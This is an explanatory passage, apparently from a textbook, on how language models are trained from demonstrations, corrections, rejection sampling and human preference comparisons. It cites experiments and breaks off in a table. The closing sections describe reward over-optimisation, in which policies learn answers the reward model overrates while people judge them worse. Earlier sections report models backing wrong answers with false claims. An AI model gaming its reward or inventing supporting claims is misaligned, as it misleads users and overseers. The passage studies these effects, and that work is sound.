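Even when the probability of a false start in the training data was 0.2, the model took back fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. Suppose two next steps are possible and eight are not, and half of all steps in the data begin falsely. Each possible step then has a probability of 0.25 and each impossible one about 0.06, so a model that favours the likeliest option still starts correctly. Ye and colleagues also tried leaving the false starts out of the loss, so that the model would learn only the corrections, and found this generally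 unnecessary.

Detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. In about 60% of cases, a model trained only on correct solutions already represented internally that the step it had just begun was impossible. Ye and colleagues used a detector of these signals to send the model back for another try, but this raised accuracy on the 23-operation problems only from 78% to about 80%. The retry could produce a better step only by chance, whereas the models trained on corrections had learned what to do next.

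These passages serve the same purpose as the shifted camera images in Pomerleau's van, with software supplying both the state and the label. The mistakes are random and may differ from the ones the model makes, so the data is not on-policy. Ye and colleagues found that simply inserting a random later step of the same solution as the "mistake" worked nearly as well as carefully designed errors. However, every mistake in their data is retracted immediately, before any later step depends on it. A wrong product that has already been used in three more calculations is harder to correct. They also don't claim that their artificial data would directly improve a commercial model.

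It also mattered when the model was trained on corrections. After pretraining on correct solutions alone, fine-tuning that adjusted few parameters failed to teach correction in every configuration the researchers tried. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked, but only with so much data that it amounted to a second pretraining. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that write out protein fragments. Including errors with corrections in pretraining improved precision for all nine species, but including them in fine-tuning made almost no difference. The fine-tuned models never used the correction marker.

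Fine-tuning on corrections has had mixed results in models pretrained on ordinary text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured a "blind spot", the failure to correct a mistake in the model's own text that it would correct in someone else's. Fine-tuning on examples of errors and corrections reduced this blind spot by 76%. *First Try Matters* (2025) used 6,000 mathematics problems to build five fine-tuning sets, across which the share of solutions containing a real correction rose from 0% to 100%. Increasing this share did not improve the model's chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one.

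These experiments differ in training data as well as in the stage of training. The models in *First Try Matters* learned from solutions that already contained a lot of checking, even where there was nothing to correct. Unlike web text, the artificial models' pretraining data contained no mistakes. The claim that corrections must come in pretraining is therefore well supported only for models pretrained on data without mistakes.

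### Mid-training on the model's own continuations

Developers often continue pretraining on a narrower corpus, such as mathematics or code, before they fine-tune a model. This stage, called *mid-training*, normally keeps the next-token objective and uses prefixes written entirely by people rather than by the model. In *Beyond Passive Imitation*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the recorded next tokens with a teacher's judgement of the model's own continuations.

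A small model was used to find places in a billion tokens of mathematical web text where the next token was hard to predict. The text before each place, up to 1,024 tokens, became a prompt, which the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, continued for up to 512 tokens. At every step, the student's probabilities for its 16 most likely tokens were compared with a larger model's. This gave 435,049 prompts without anyone writing questions or answers. Each state begins with text from the corpus, so the states are not purely the student's, but they do include the student's own mistakes.

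For the test, the student generated 16 answers to each problem in MATH-500. The first column shows the share of problems with at least one correct answer, and the second shows the share of all answers that were correct.

| Model | At least one of 16 correct | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Student before mid-training | 76.6% | 18.5% |
| After next-token training on the corpus | 18.2% | 1.5% |
| After training on its own continuations, 4-billion-parameter teacher | 82.8% | 30.5% |
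| After training on its own continuations, 14-billion-parameter teacher | 82.4% | 29.9% |

The comparison with next-token training is not very informative, because Zheng and colleagues trained that baseline with a learning rate ten times higher, and its fall from 76.6% to 18.2% suggests that the training damaged the model. The same next-token recipe improved a different model, Llama-3.2-3B. Compared with the student before mid-training, which is a fairer baseline, the gains are real but limited to one student and one subject.

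It is also unclear what the student learned. The 4-billion-parameter teacher averages only 21.3% on this test, so a student that only copied it would not reach 30.5%. With the larger teacher, the average had already risen to 29.4% after 100 of 1,132 training steps. This fast gain suggests that the student mainly became more consistent at producing solutions it could already find, or better at putting answers in the format the grader accepted. The first column, a rough measure of coverage, rose by only about six points.

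A teacher's feedback on the student's own text may not be a good way to add facts. In artificial experiments, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) compared teaching a new procedure with teaching new facts. After training on 20,000 prompts, all four students carried out the procedure correctly in over 95% of their attempts, but none got more than about 30% right when the answers depended on facts they hadn't seen. A student that hasn't learned a number spreads its probability over many candidates and rarely writes the right one. Recorded text contains the number whether or not the student would have produced it, which is a reason to keep some ordinary next-token training.

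### A corpus has no designated expert

In Ye and colleagues' artificial corpus, a retraction always follows a false start, and one false start does not make another more likely at a later step. Real writers who make one mistake, by contrast, are more likely to make others.

Suppose 90% of the solutions in a corpus come from careful writers, who get 1% of steps wrong, and 10% come from careless writers, who get 20% wrong, and that none of them retract mistakes. The chance of a mistake at the first step is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 2.9\%$. After one mistake, the probability that the writer is careless is $0.02/0.029$, or 69%, and the chance that the next step is also wrong rises to 14.1%. After two mistakes in a row, the chance of a third is 19.6%.

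A model that has perfectly learned this corpus reproduces those numbers, so having seen flawed text in training does not make it write like the careful majority. Sinha and colleagues suggested this kind of imitation as a cause of self-conditioning. More text from the same writers would not help, because the training objective rewards inferring who is writing. DAgger avoids this problem because someone has chosen which expert provides the labels.

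*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code, tended to write worse code than it was capable of when the user's code contained subtle mistakes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes this to unwanted imitation of the training data. Larger versions of Codex wrote better code after both clean and faulty prompts, but the gap in quality between the two widened with size, as one would expect if larger models are better at recognising a careless writer.

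*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found that models did much better when they could first repair the code they were given, which ordinary completion does not allow.

A related problem occurs when the model makes the first mistake itself and then supports it with another false claim. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always answered yes or no in the first word, before any reasoning. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and supported this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9,677, although it could tell in a separate conversation that 13 is not a factor. When the researchers presented such false claims on their own, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

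The models therefore often had the knowledge to avoid the second error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models failed to use it because training teaches them to stay consistent with their context. In human writing, an explanation after "No" normally supports the "No". Asking the models to reason step by step made them far more accurate, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures contained a false claim of this kind. Zhang and colleagues proposed fixing this by training on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by an apology and the correct solution.

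Newer models have had much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, and the strongest ones resist wrong context better. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two failed solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Averaged with equal weight over four sets of competition mathematics problems, their results with one failed solution were:

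| Model | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so the small drops for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are uncertain. Cheng and colleagues chose problems that other models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and easier problems might show less harm. The failed solutions also came from other models and were in the prompt, so the test doesn't quite match the case of a model halfway through its own faulty answer.

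Accuracy still fell on most tasks when the prompt stated that the earlier solution was wrong, so the harm did not come only from failing to notice the mistake. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, the models' new attempts were closer to the wrong solution when they had seen it than when they had not. Fine-tuning models to start from scratch after judging a solution wrong recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

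## Demonstrations: human-written answers as a fixed set of labels

A pretraining corpus has no designated expert, so developers choose one afterwards. They have people write demonstrations and continue training the pretrained model on them. This step, called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), is still behaviour cloning, but it uses far less text than pretraining.

### From a prompt to a label

The developer first collects prompts, ideally like the ones users will send, and a person writes an answer to each. Prompt and answer together form one sequence of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_K$. Training minimises

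$$-\sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j \log \pi_\theta(z_j \mid z_{<j})$$

summed over all demonstrations, where $m_j$ is 0 for tokens of the prompt and 1 for tokens of the answer. In pretraining, $m_j$ is 1 everywhere. The zeros are there because the developer wants a model that answers word problems, and has no use for one that writes them.

Suppose the pencil problem takes 45 tokens and a person's solution takes 300. The model processes all 345, but only the solution's 300 tokens count towards the loss. The solution therefore labels 300 states, all on the expert's path. The set is fixed, so a second pass through the data repeats the same 300 states.

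### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, built from GPT-3, are a well-documented early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. The demonstrations covered 12,725 training prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and OpenAI's customers wrote 1,430.

The contractors had to write prompts because customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3 at that time. Some prompts set an arbitrary task, some gave an instruction with several worked examples, and some were based on uses people had named when applying for access. The total overstates how much the contractors wrote, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by varying the worked examples included with it. The customer prompts came from a web page for trying out an earlier version of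 the model. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from each customer.

The answers were short, with an average of 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers'. That makes roughly

$$11{,}295 \times 38 + 1{,}430 \times 88 \approx 555{,}000$$

labelled states. At five seconds a token, writing them would take about 770 hours, compared with 428,000 hours for labelling every token in Thinking Machines' run.

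Contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. They liked plain GPT-3 least. GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt containing examples did better, the model trained on demonstrations did better still, and the models further trained on human preferences did best.

The choice of prompts mattered more than the number of examples. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. The FLAN version won 29.8% of comparisons against the model trained on the demonstrations, and the T0 version won 26.8%. Public collections tend to contain tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

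Preference data did have some influence on the demonstration-trained model. The researchers made 16 passes through the demonstrations. Log-loss on held-back demonstrations was lowest after one pass, but further passes still improved people's ratings, so the researchers chose the final version using a reward model trained on human preferences. Log-loss and ratings can disagree because log-loss is never measured on prefixes the model wrote itself.

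### Who writes the demonstrations now

*Grove MoE* (2025) describes a training recipe that starts from 1 to 2 million examples combining human annotations with open-source material. Because human-written data is scarce and expensive, the developers then built a much larger set by generating new prompts, having several language models answer them, and filtering the results. Rules removed bad answers to code, mathematics and logic problems, and a language model graded everything against a detailed rubric. People wrote at most the starting set, and perhaps much less, since open-source collections can also contain model-written answers.

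The fine-tuning set for OLMo 2, an open model, has about 930,000 examples, 73 times as many as InstructGPT's. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes replacing all of them with a similar number of model-generated examples. The resulting model performed comparably on every benchmark except one, even though the new set had only 850 million tokens and the original had 1.3 billion. But the generated examples were designed to resemble the original ones, so they still depend on whoever first decided what a good answer looks like.

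### Why a few demonstrations can be enough

When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time, it produced three more story assignments. When they asked what a list in a program was for, it produced four multiple-choice options. Both are reasonable continuations for a model trained on web text, where such requests often come from pages of exercises. These outputs show that GPT-3 was continuing the wrong kind of document, not that it was unable to answer.

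Each demonstration is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. Suppose a pretrained model gives a probability of 1% to "the next writer will answer the request", and each demonstration is ten times more likely if that is true than if it is false. After two demonstrations the odds are about even, and after four they are about 100 to 1. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but the model learns the format quickly for the same reason, because every demonstration shares it. A fact about one village may appear in only one demonstration, and it is no evidence about the next village.

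*LIMA* (2023) made the best-known case for small sets. The LIMA model was fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and judges tended to prefer its answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which was trained on 52 times as many. Google's Bard gave a better answer than LIMA 42% of the time. The paper also proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had described InstructGPT's training similarly, as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the computing and data of pretraining.

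These comparisons are better evidence of a model's style than of its knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on the answers of commercial ones. Imitation improved their style and their adherence to instructions, but they remained well behind the commercial models in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing this gap. A judge who sees a fluent, well-organised answer may therefore overrate what the model knows.

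Later experiments support the hypothesis on knowledge but not on skills. In *It's All Training* (2026), two models with 600 million parameters, pretrained on web text, could not give valid answers to multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on about 140,000 examples taught them the format, but they then scored 24.0% and 25.6% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic and professional knowledge where guessing gives 25%. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues in which format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more.

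Even teaching a model the manner of its answers can take more than a small set of demonstrations. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model separately on 3,468 crowd-written answers and on the much larger Tülu 3 collection. With the larger set, the model obeyed all explicit, checkable instructions on 71.7% of prompts, up from 57.5% with the smaller one, but its score on school mathematics was lower, at 80.7% rather than 83.6%. The two sets also differ in content, so size may not be the whole reason. Still, users can impose a great many rules like "answer in two paragraphs", and a model may need to see a good number of them.

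Part of the dispute is about what words mean. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics assume that a few examples should fully bring out any ability a model already has, so they count slow improvement as a refutation. A defender can reply that the model already had the ability but it was hard to bring out.

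### When the expert knows more than the model

A person who knows Benedict answers the question "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County". The model being trained lacks this information and would guess Louisiana or Texas. The state contains only the question, which gives no evidence for "Hubbard County". Training can make the model memorise this answer, but it may also teach a more general habit of confidently naming a place whenever someone asks where something is.

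Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, asked why copying human-written answers shouldn't be enough to train a good assistant. One reply is that the writer and the model know different things. Schulman (2023), in the talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argued that behaviour cloning is not enough to prevent *hallucination*, in which a model states falsehoods as facts. In the version of the argument given by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuning rewards the model for answering every example, whether or not it has the knowledge to do so. The writer of a demonstration can't easily avoid this, because the right label is "Hubbard County" for a model that knows the answer and "I don't know" for one that doesn't, and the writer can't see what each model knows.

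Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, had already analysed a related problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model trains on recordings of this without being told where the prize was. It learns, correctly, that each box is chosen half the time. It also learns that whoever opens a box finds a prize:

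$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1 opened}) = 1$$

This is true of the expert, whose choice reveals where the prize is. When the model picks a box, its choice reveals nothing, and the correct probability is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1 opened})) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$$

where $do$ means that the choice was made without knowledge of where the prize is. The model nevertheless expects the prize with certainty, because it treats its own guess as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

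A language model that doesn't know when a chemist was born might write "1931". People who state a birth year in a biography usually know it, so the model then treats the year as fact and writes that she graduated in 1953. This is another possible explanation for the false supporting claims that Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4's answers. The problem is smaller when the prompt contains what the expert knew, as when a user supplies an article and asks for a summary.

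Ortega and colleagues show that training can remove the delusion if the error signal is counterfactual, meaning roughly that it reflects what the expert would have done in the learner's place. DAgger labels provide such a signal. If the expert often has to correct the model's guesses, such as "born in 1931", the model learns that its own guesses are poor evidence. But correcting the year to "1929" again trains the model to state something it doesn't know. To avoid both problems, the expert would have to write what a sensible person with the model's knowledge would write, such as "I'm not sure of the year".

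### Testing the mismatch

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model learns facts it didn't know. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size and tested it on other questions.

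The unknown facts took much longer to learn. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the harm was plain:

| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Accuracy on all test questions, best point | After 50 passes | Accuracy on questions it had always got right, best point | After 50 passes |
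|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture, 36% unknown | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

"Always" and "sometimes" refer to the model's most probable answer. With the natural mixture, the drop in accuracy is small, and stopping training early avoids most of it. The second row also counts against the strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Training on half-known facts raised accuracy on other half-known facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on well-known facts, so the demonstrations made the model better at retrieving facts it had already learned.

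Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the damage in smaller open models. After Qwen 2.5-1.5B learned a mixture of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether a habit of groundless answering caused the loss. They taught the model up to a million invented places, each paired with a real country. Some had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knew neither kind beforehand, so the habit should have formed equally in both cases. Yet at a million facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the plausible names and by between 0 and 4 with the identifiers. They conclude that new facts do harm mostly by interfering with stored facts about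 similar names. Adding a penalty for departing from the model's own earlier probabilities cut the original 15-point loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model could previously answer, so their experiment explains why a model forgets. Schulman's argument is about what a model does with questions it could never answer. Both accounts could therefore be right, but about different errors.

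Becker and colleagues came closer to testing the habit itself. They broke crowd-written answers into separate claims and tested whether Qwen3-4B-Base could recall each one, using five questions with two attempts at each. About a fifth of the claims that required knowledge failed the test, which gives an idea of how common the mismatch is in ordinary demonstrations. They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in each set, and varied only which of the claims requiring knowledge stayed in the answers. Each version had to write biographies of 500 people:

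| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Claims that evidence supported | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose answers stayed within its knowledge learned to refuse often, as one would expect from Schulman's argument. This version also produced the fewest correct claims, so its improvement comes largely from saying less. In a related run, a model trained on answers filtered for recall refused 30 of 541 instruction-following prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. The three-way comparison covers one model and one dataset, and the filtering removed more claims per answer in some versions than in others.

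Filtering every answer in this way takes a lot of work. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes an easier remedy, adding a small number of known facts late in training, and reports that this reduces hallucination.

### Editing the model's own answers

Developers can also start from text that the learner wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a practice in which a model writes a first draft, people edit it, and the edited text is used as a starting point for a larger synthetic dataset.

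In the pencil problem, an editor would change 398 to 408 at token 60, then correct the numbers that depend on it. The first 59 labels repeat what the model wrote, and the label at token 60 is the kind DAgger collects. From token 61 on, every prefix contains the editor's 408, so the model still gets no practice in recovering from the error. So 60 of the 400 labels are for states on the model's own path, including the one where it went wrong. A solution written from scratch may leave that path within a few words. Editing is also fairly quick. At two minutes each, 12,725 answers would take about 424 hours.

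Whether editing closes the gap in knowledge depends on how the editor corrects errors. Deleting a wrong birth year keeps the answer within what the model knows, but replacing it with the right year reintroduces the mismatch.

Becker and colleagues tested a version of this with a language model as the editor. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote its own answers to questions that required knowledge, and the editor removed claims that Wikipedia did not support. They scored the trained models by the average share of claims in an answer that evidence supported, counting a refusal as fully supported:

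| Training answers | Score on 500 varied subjects | Score on 500 biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 74.4 | 34.1 |
| Written by the model, unchecked | 74.4 | 33.4 |
| Written by the model, unsupported claims removed | 78.3 | 39.9 |
| Written by people, claims the model couldn't recall removed | 84.1 | 76.4 |

Answers in the model's own words did not help until their errors were removed. The last row scores highest even though people wrote the original answers, but it also has by far the most refusals, including 252 in the biographies. Factual accuracy therefore seems to depend less on who wrote an answer than on whether its claims are true and within the model's knowledge.

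### Keeping only the answers that pass

*Rejection sampling* needs no editor. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or another model checks them, and the developer trains the model on those that pass. If the model solves the pencil problem in 30% of attempts, 16 attempts will yield 4.8 correct solutions on average, and at least one in 99.7% of cases. When the learner writes the attempts, it reaches every state in them unaided, and no answer requires a fact it couldn't produce. The method mainly teaches the model to do reliably what it already does sometimes. Grove MoE collected its candidate answers from other models, so they lacked the advantage of being the learner's own and were closer to demonstrations by a new set of experts.

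The surviving answers over-represent easy problems. With 16 attempts each, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about 14 solutions on average, and one that it solves 1% of the time contributes 0.16. Developers can correct for this by keeping the same number of solutions per problem, provided that the hard problems have any. The surviving answers also depend on the quality of the check. A program that checks only the final answer will accept a solution containing the error "398 − 158 = 250" if its final answer, 50, is correct.

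Few of the answers that pass the check show the model recovering from a mistake. Suppose the model writes a wrong product in 20% of its solutions and corrects it in a tenth of those, and that its other solutions are all correct. Then 82% of the solutions pass, and only about one in 41 of these contains a mistake and its correction. The check discards the 18% in which the model never corrected its mistake, so training includes none of the states where it most needed an expert.

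## Preference data: judging the model's own answers instead of correcting them

Rejection sampling discards every solution that fails the check. Preference data uses failures too, because a person comparing two of the model's answers provides information about the worse one as well as the better one.

### What a comparison tells the learner

A DAgger expert and a preference judge both label text that the learner wrote, but the judge only picks the better of two finished answers instead of supplying the right action.

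A choice between two options carries at most one *bit* of information, the amount in the answer to one yes-or-no question. By the same measure, a 300-token demonstration would carry 300 bits if the model had given each token a probability of 0.5, though many of those bits would concern only word choice. Real comparisons carry less than one bit because judges disagree. The contractors who compared answers for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If one answer in each pair is truly better and the contractors err independently, each contractor is right about 84% of the time, and each choice carries only about 0.36 bits.

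Comparisons are still attractive where judging an answer is much easier than writing one. Anyone who knows that each class gets 50 pencils can choose between the two solutions in seconds, but would need minutes to write one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They expected learning from comparisons to suit tasks where a good demonstration takes a lot of skill or time.

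But judging gets harder as the model improves. The researchers on that project agreed with each other about 80% of the time when they compared a human summary with one from a model trained only on demonstrations, and only about 65% of the time when they compared two summaries from a single model that had already learned from comparisons.

A judge is also limited to the answers the model produces. If the model almost never solves a problem, the judge can usually only identify the least bad wrong answer, whereas a demonstration supplies a correct solution however weak the model is.

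### From comparisons to scores

Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons, but in each of their main training runs the model wrote a million summaries, and every one needed a score. They therefore trained a reward model to predict people's choices and used its scores in place of human verdicts. Their procedure has three steps, which a developer can repeat:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt, from the current model and other sources, and have people choose the better one in each pair.
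2. Fit a reward model to those choices.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from where it started.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

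$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

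The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that produces one number instead of probabilities for tokens. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ is the other. If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher, this loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

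For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, but together they carry at most 18.5 bits, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together and averaged the loss over them.

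A reward model can come close to a human judge on ordinary answers. On news articles, which it had not seen in training, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with people 66.5% of the time, while people agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

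### Training against the score

In the third step, the policy writes a complete answer and receives a reward at the end:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model it started from, which was fine-tuned on demonstrations. The second term penalises answers that have become more likely than they were at the start. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the *KL divergence* between the two models, which measures how far the policy has moved. Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ in their main runs, so an answer that had become 1,000 times more likely lost 0.35 points.

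The penalty serves two purposes. It keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that would maximise the penalised reward exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0.05$, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Small differences in score therefore matter enormously to this ideal policy, even when they are errors of the reward model.

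In this stage, the policy learns from prefixes it wrote itself, which removes the mismatch that affects demonstrations. But it receives one score for all 400 tokens of a pencil solution, which doesn't single out token 60. The policy has to write many solutions before the scores show that those containing 398 do worse than those containing 408.

### The gains over demonstrations

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the one the poster had written. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered those models' scores by about five points, but people still preferred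 the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

A model that only imitated these authors would probably not beat them so often. The result is less clear evidence that judging answers works better than writing them, because the authors were ordinary Reddit users and the judges were trained contractors. A fair test would have required spending as many hours on high-quality demonstrations as on comparisons, which took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues didn't have the resources to do that.

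InstructGPT extended the method to general requests. In its best-known result, contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. This comparison combines the effects of demonstrations and preferences, because GPT-3 was trained on neither. InstructGPT also won 73.4% of comparisons against the 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone, which is a better measure of the preference stage. However, InstructGPT had received extra human labels from rankings on 33,000 prompts.

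Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the models had learned only the preferences of the contractors who trained them. They divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These reward models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

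The policy now trains on its own text, but distribution shift returns in the reward model, which learned from people's comparisons of answers from earlier policies. As the policy changes, it produces kinds of answers that nobody has compared, and the reward model still has to score them.

This shift is more harmful than a change of subject, such as the move from Reddit posts to news, because the policy learns to write whatever scores highest, including answers the reward model overrates. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 answers, its score will be about 3.5 points above average, but only about half of that gain, 1.8 points, will be true quality.

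Training a policy too hard against a reward model can make its answers worse, an effect called *over-optimisation*. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had people judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, although the predicted preference for them stayed high. Eventually, people tended to like a summary less when its score was higher.

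Measuring overoptimization precisely with people would take a great many comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human judges. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", standard and used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score.

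Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed a different formula for each method of optimisation:

$$R_{\text{Best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The first returns to its starting level at 4 times the KL divergence where it peaks, and the second at $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times. Gao and colleagues chose the Best-of-$N$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then found that its predictions held for up to 60,000.

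In this experiment, the KL penalty was no better than stopping early. It made training settle sooner, but the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that number, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, while four passes over the same data were no better than one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that this work did not produce an explicit law for the amount of preference data. Developers therefore can't use the results to calculate how many comparisons a planned amount of optimisation requires.

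The gold standard was a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, and its choices contained no random noise. Human preferences are less consistent and probably harder to model, so the exact curves may not apply to them. However, human judgements of the Reddit summaries show the same rise and fall.

### Collecting comparisons again

One remedy is to have people judge the answers the current policy writes and retrain the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues did this over the course of their project. They trained four generations of reward models, each on all the comparisons collected so far:

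| Reward model | Comparisons used in training | Summaries added since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | Summaries by people and by an early model trained on demonstrations |
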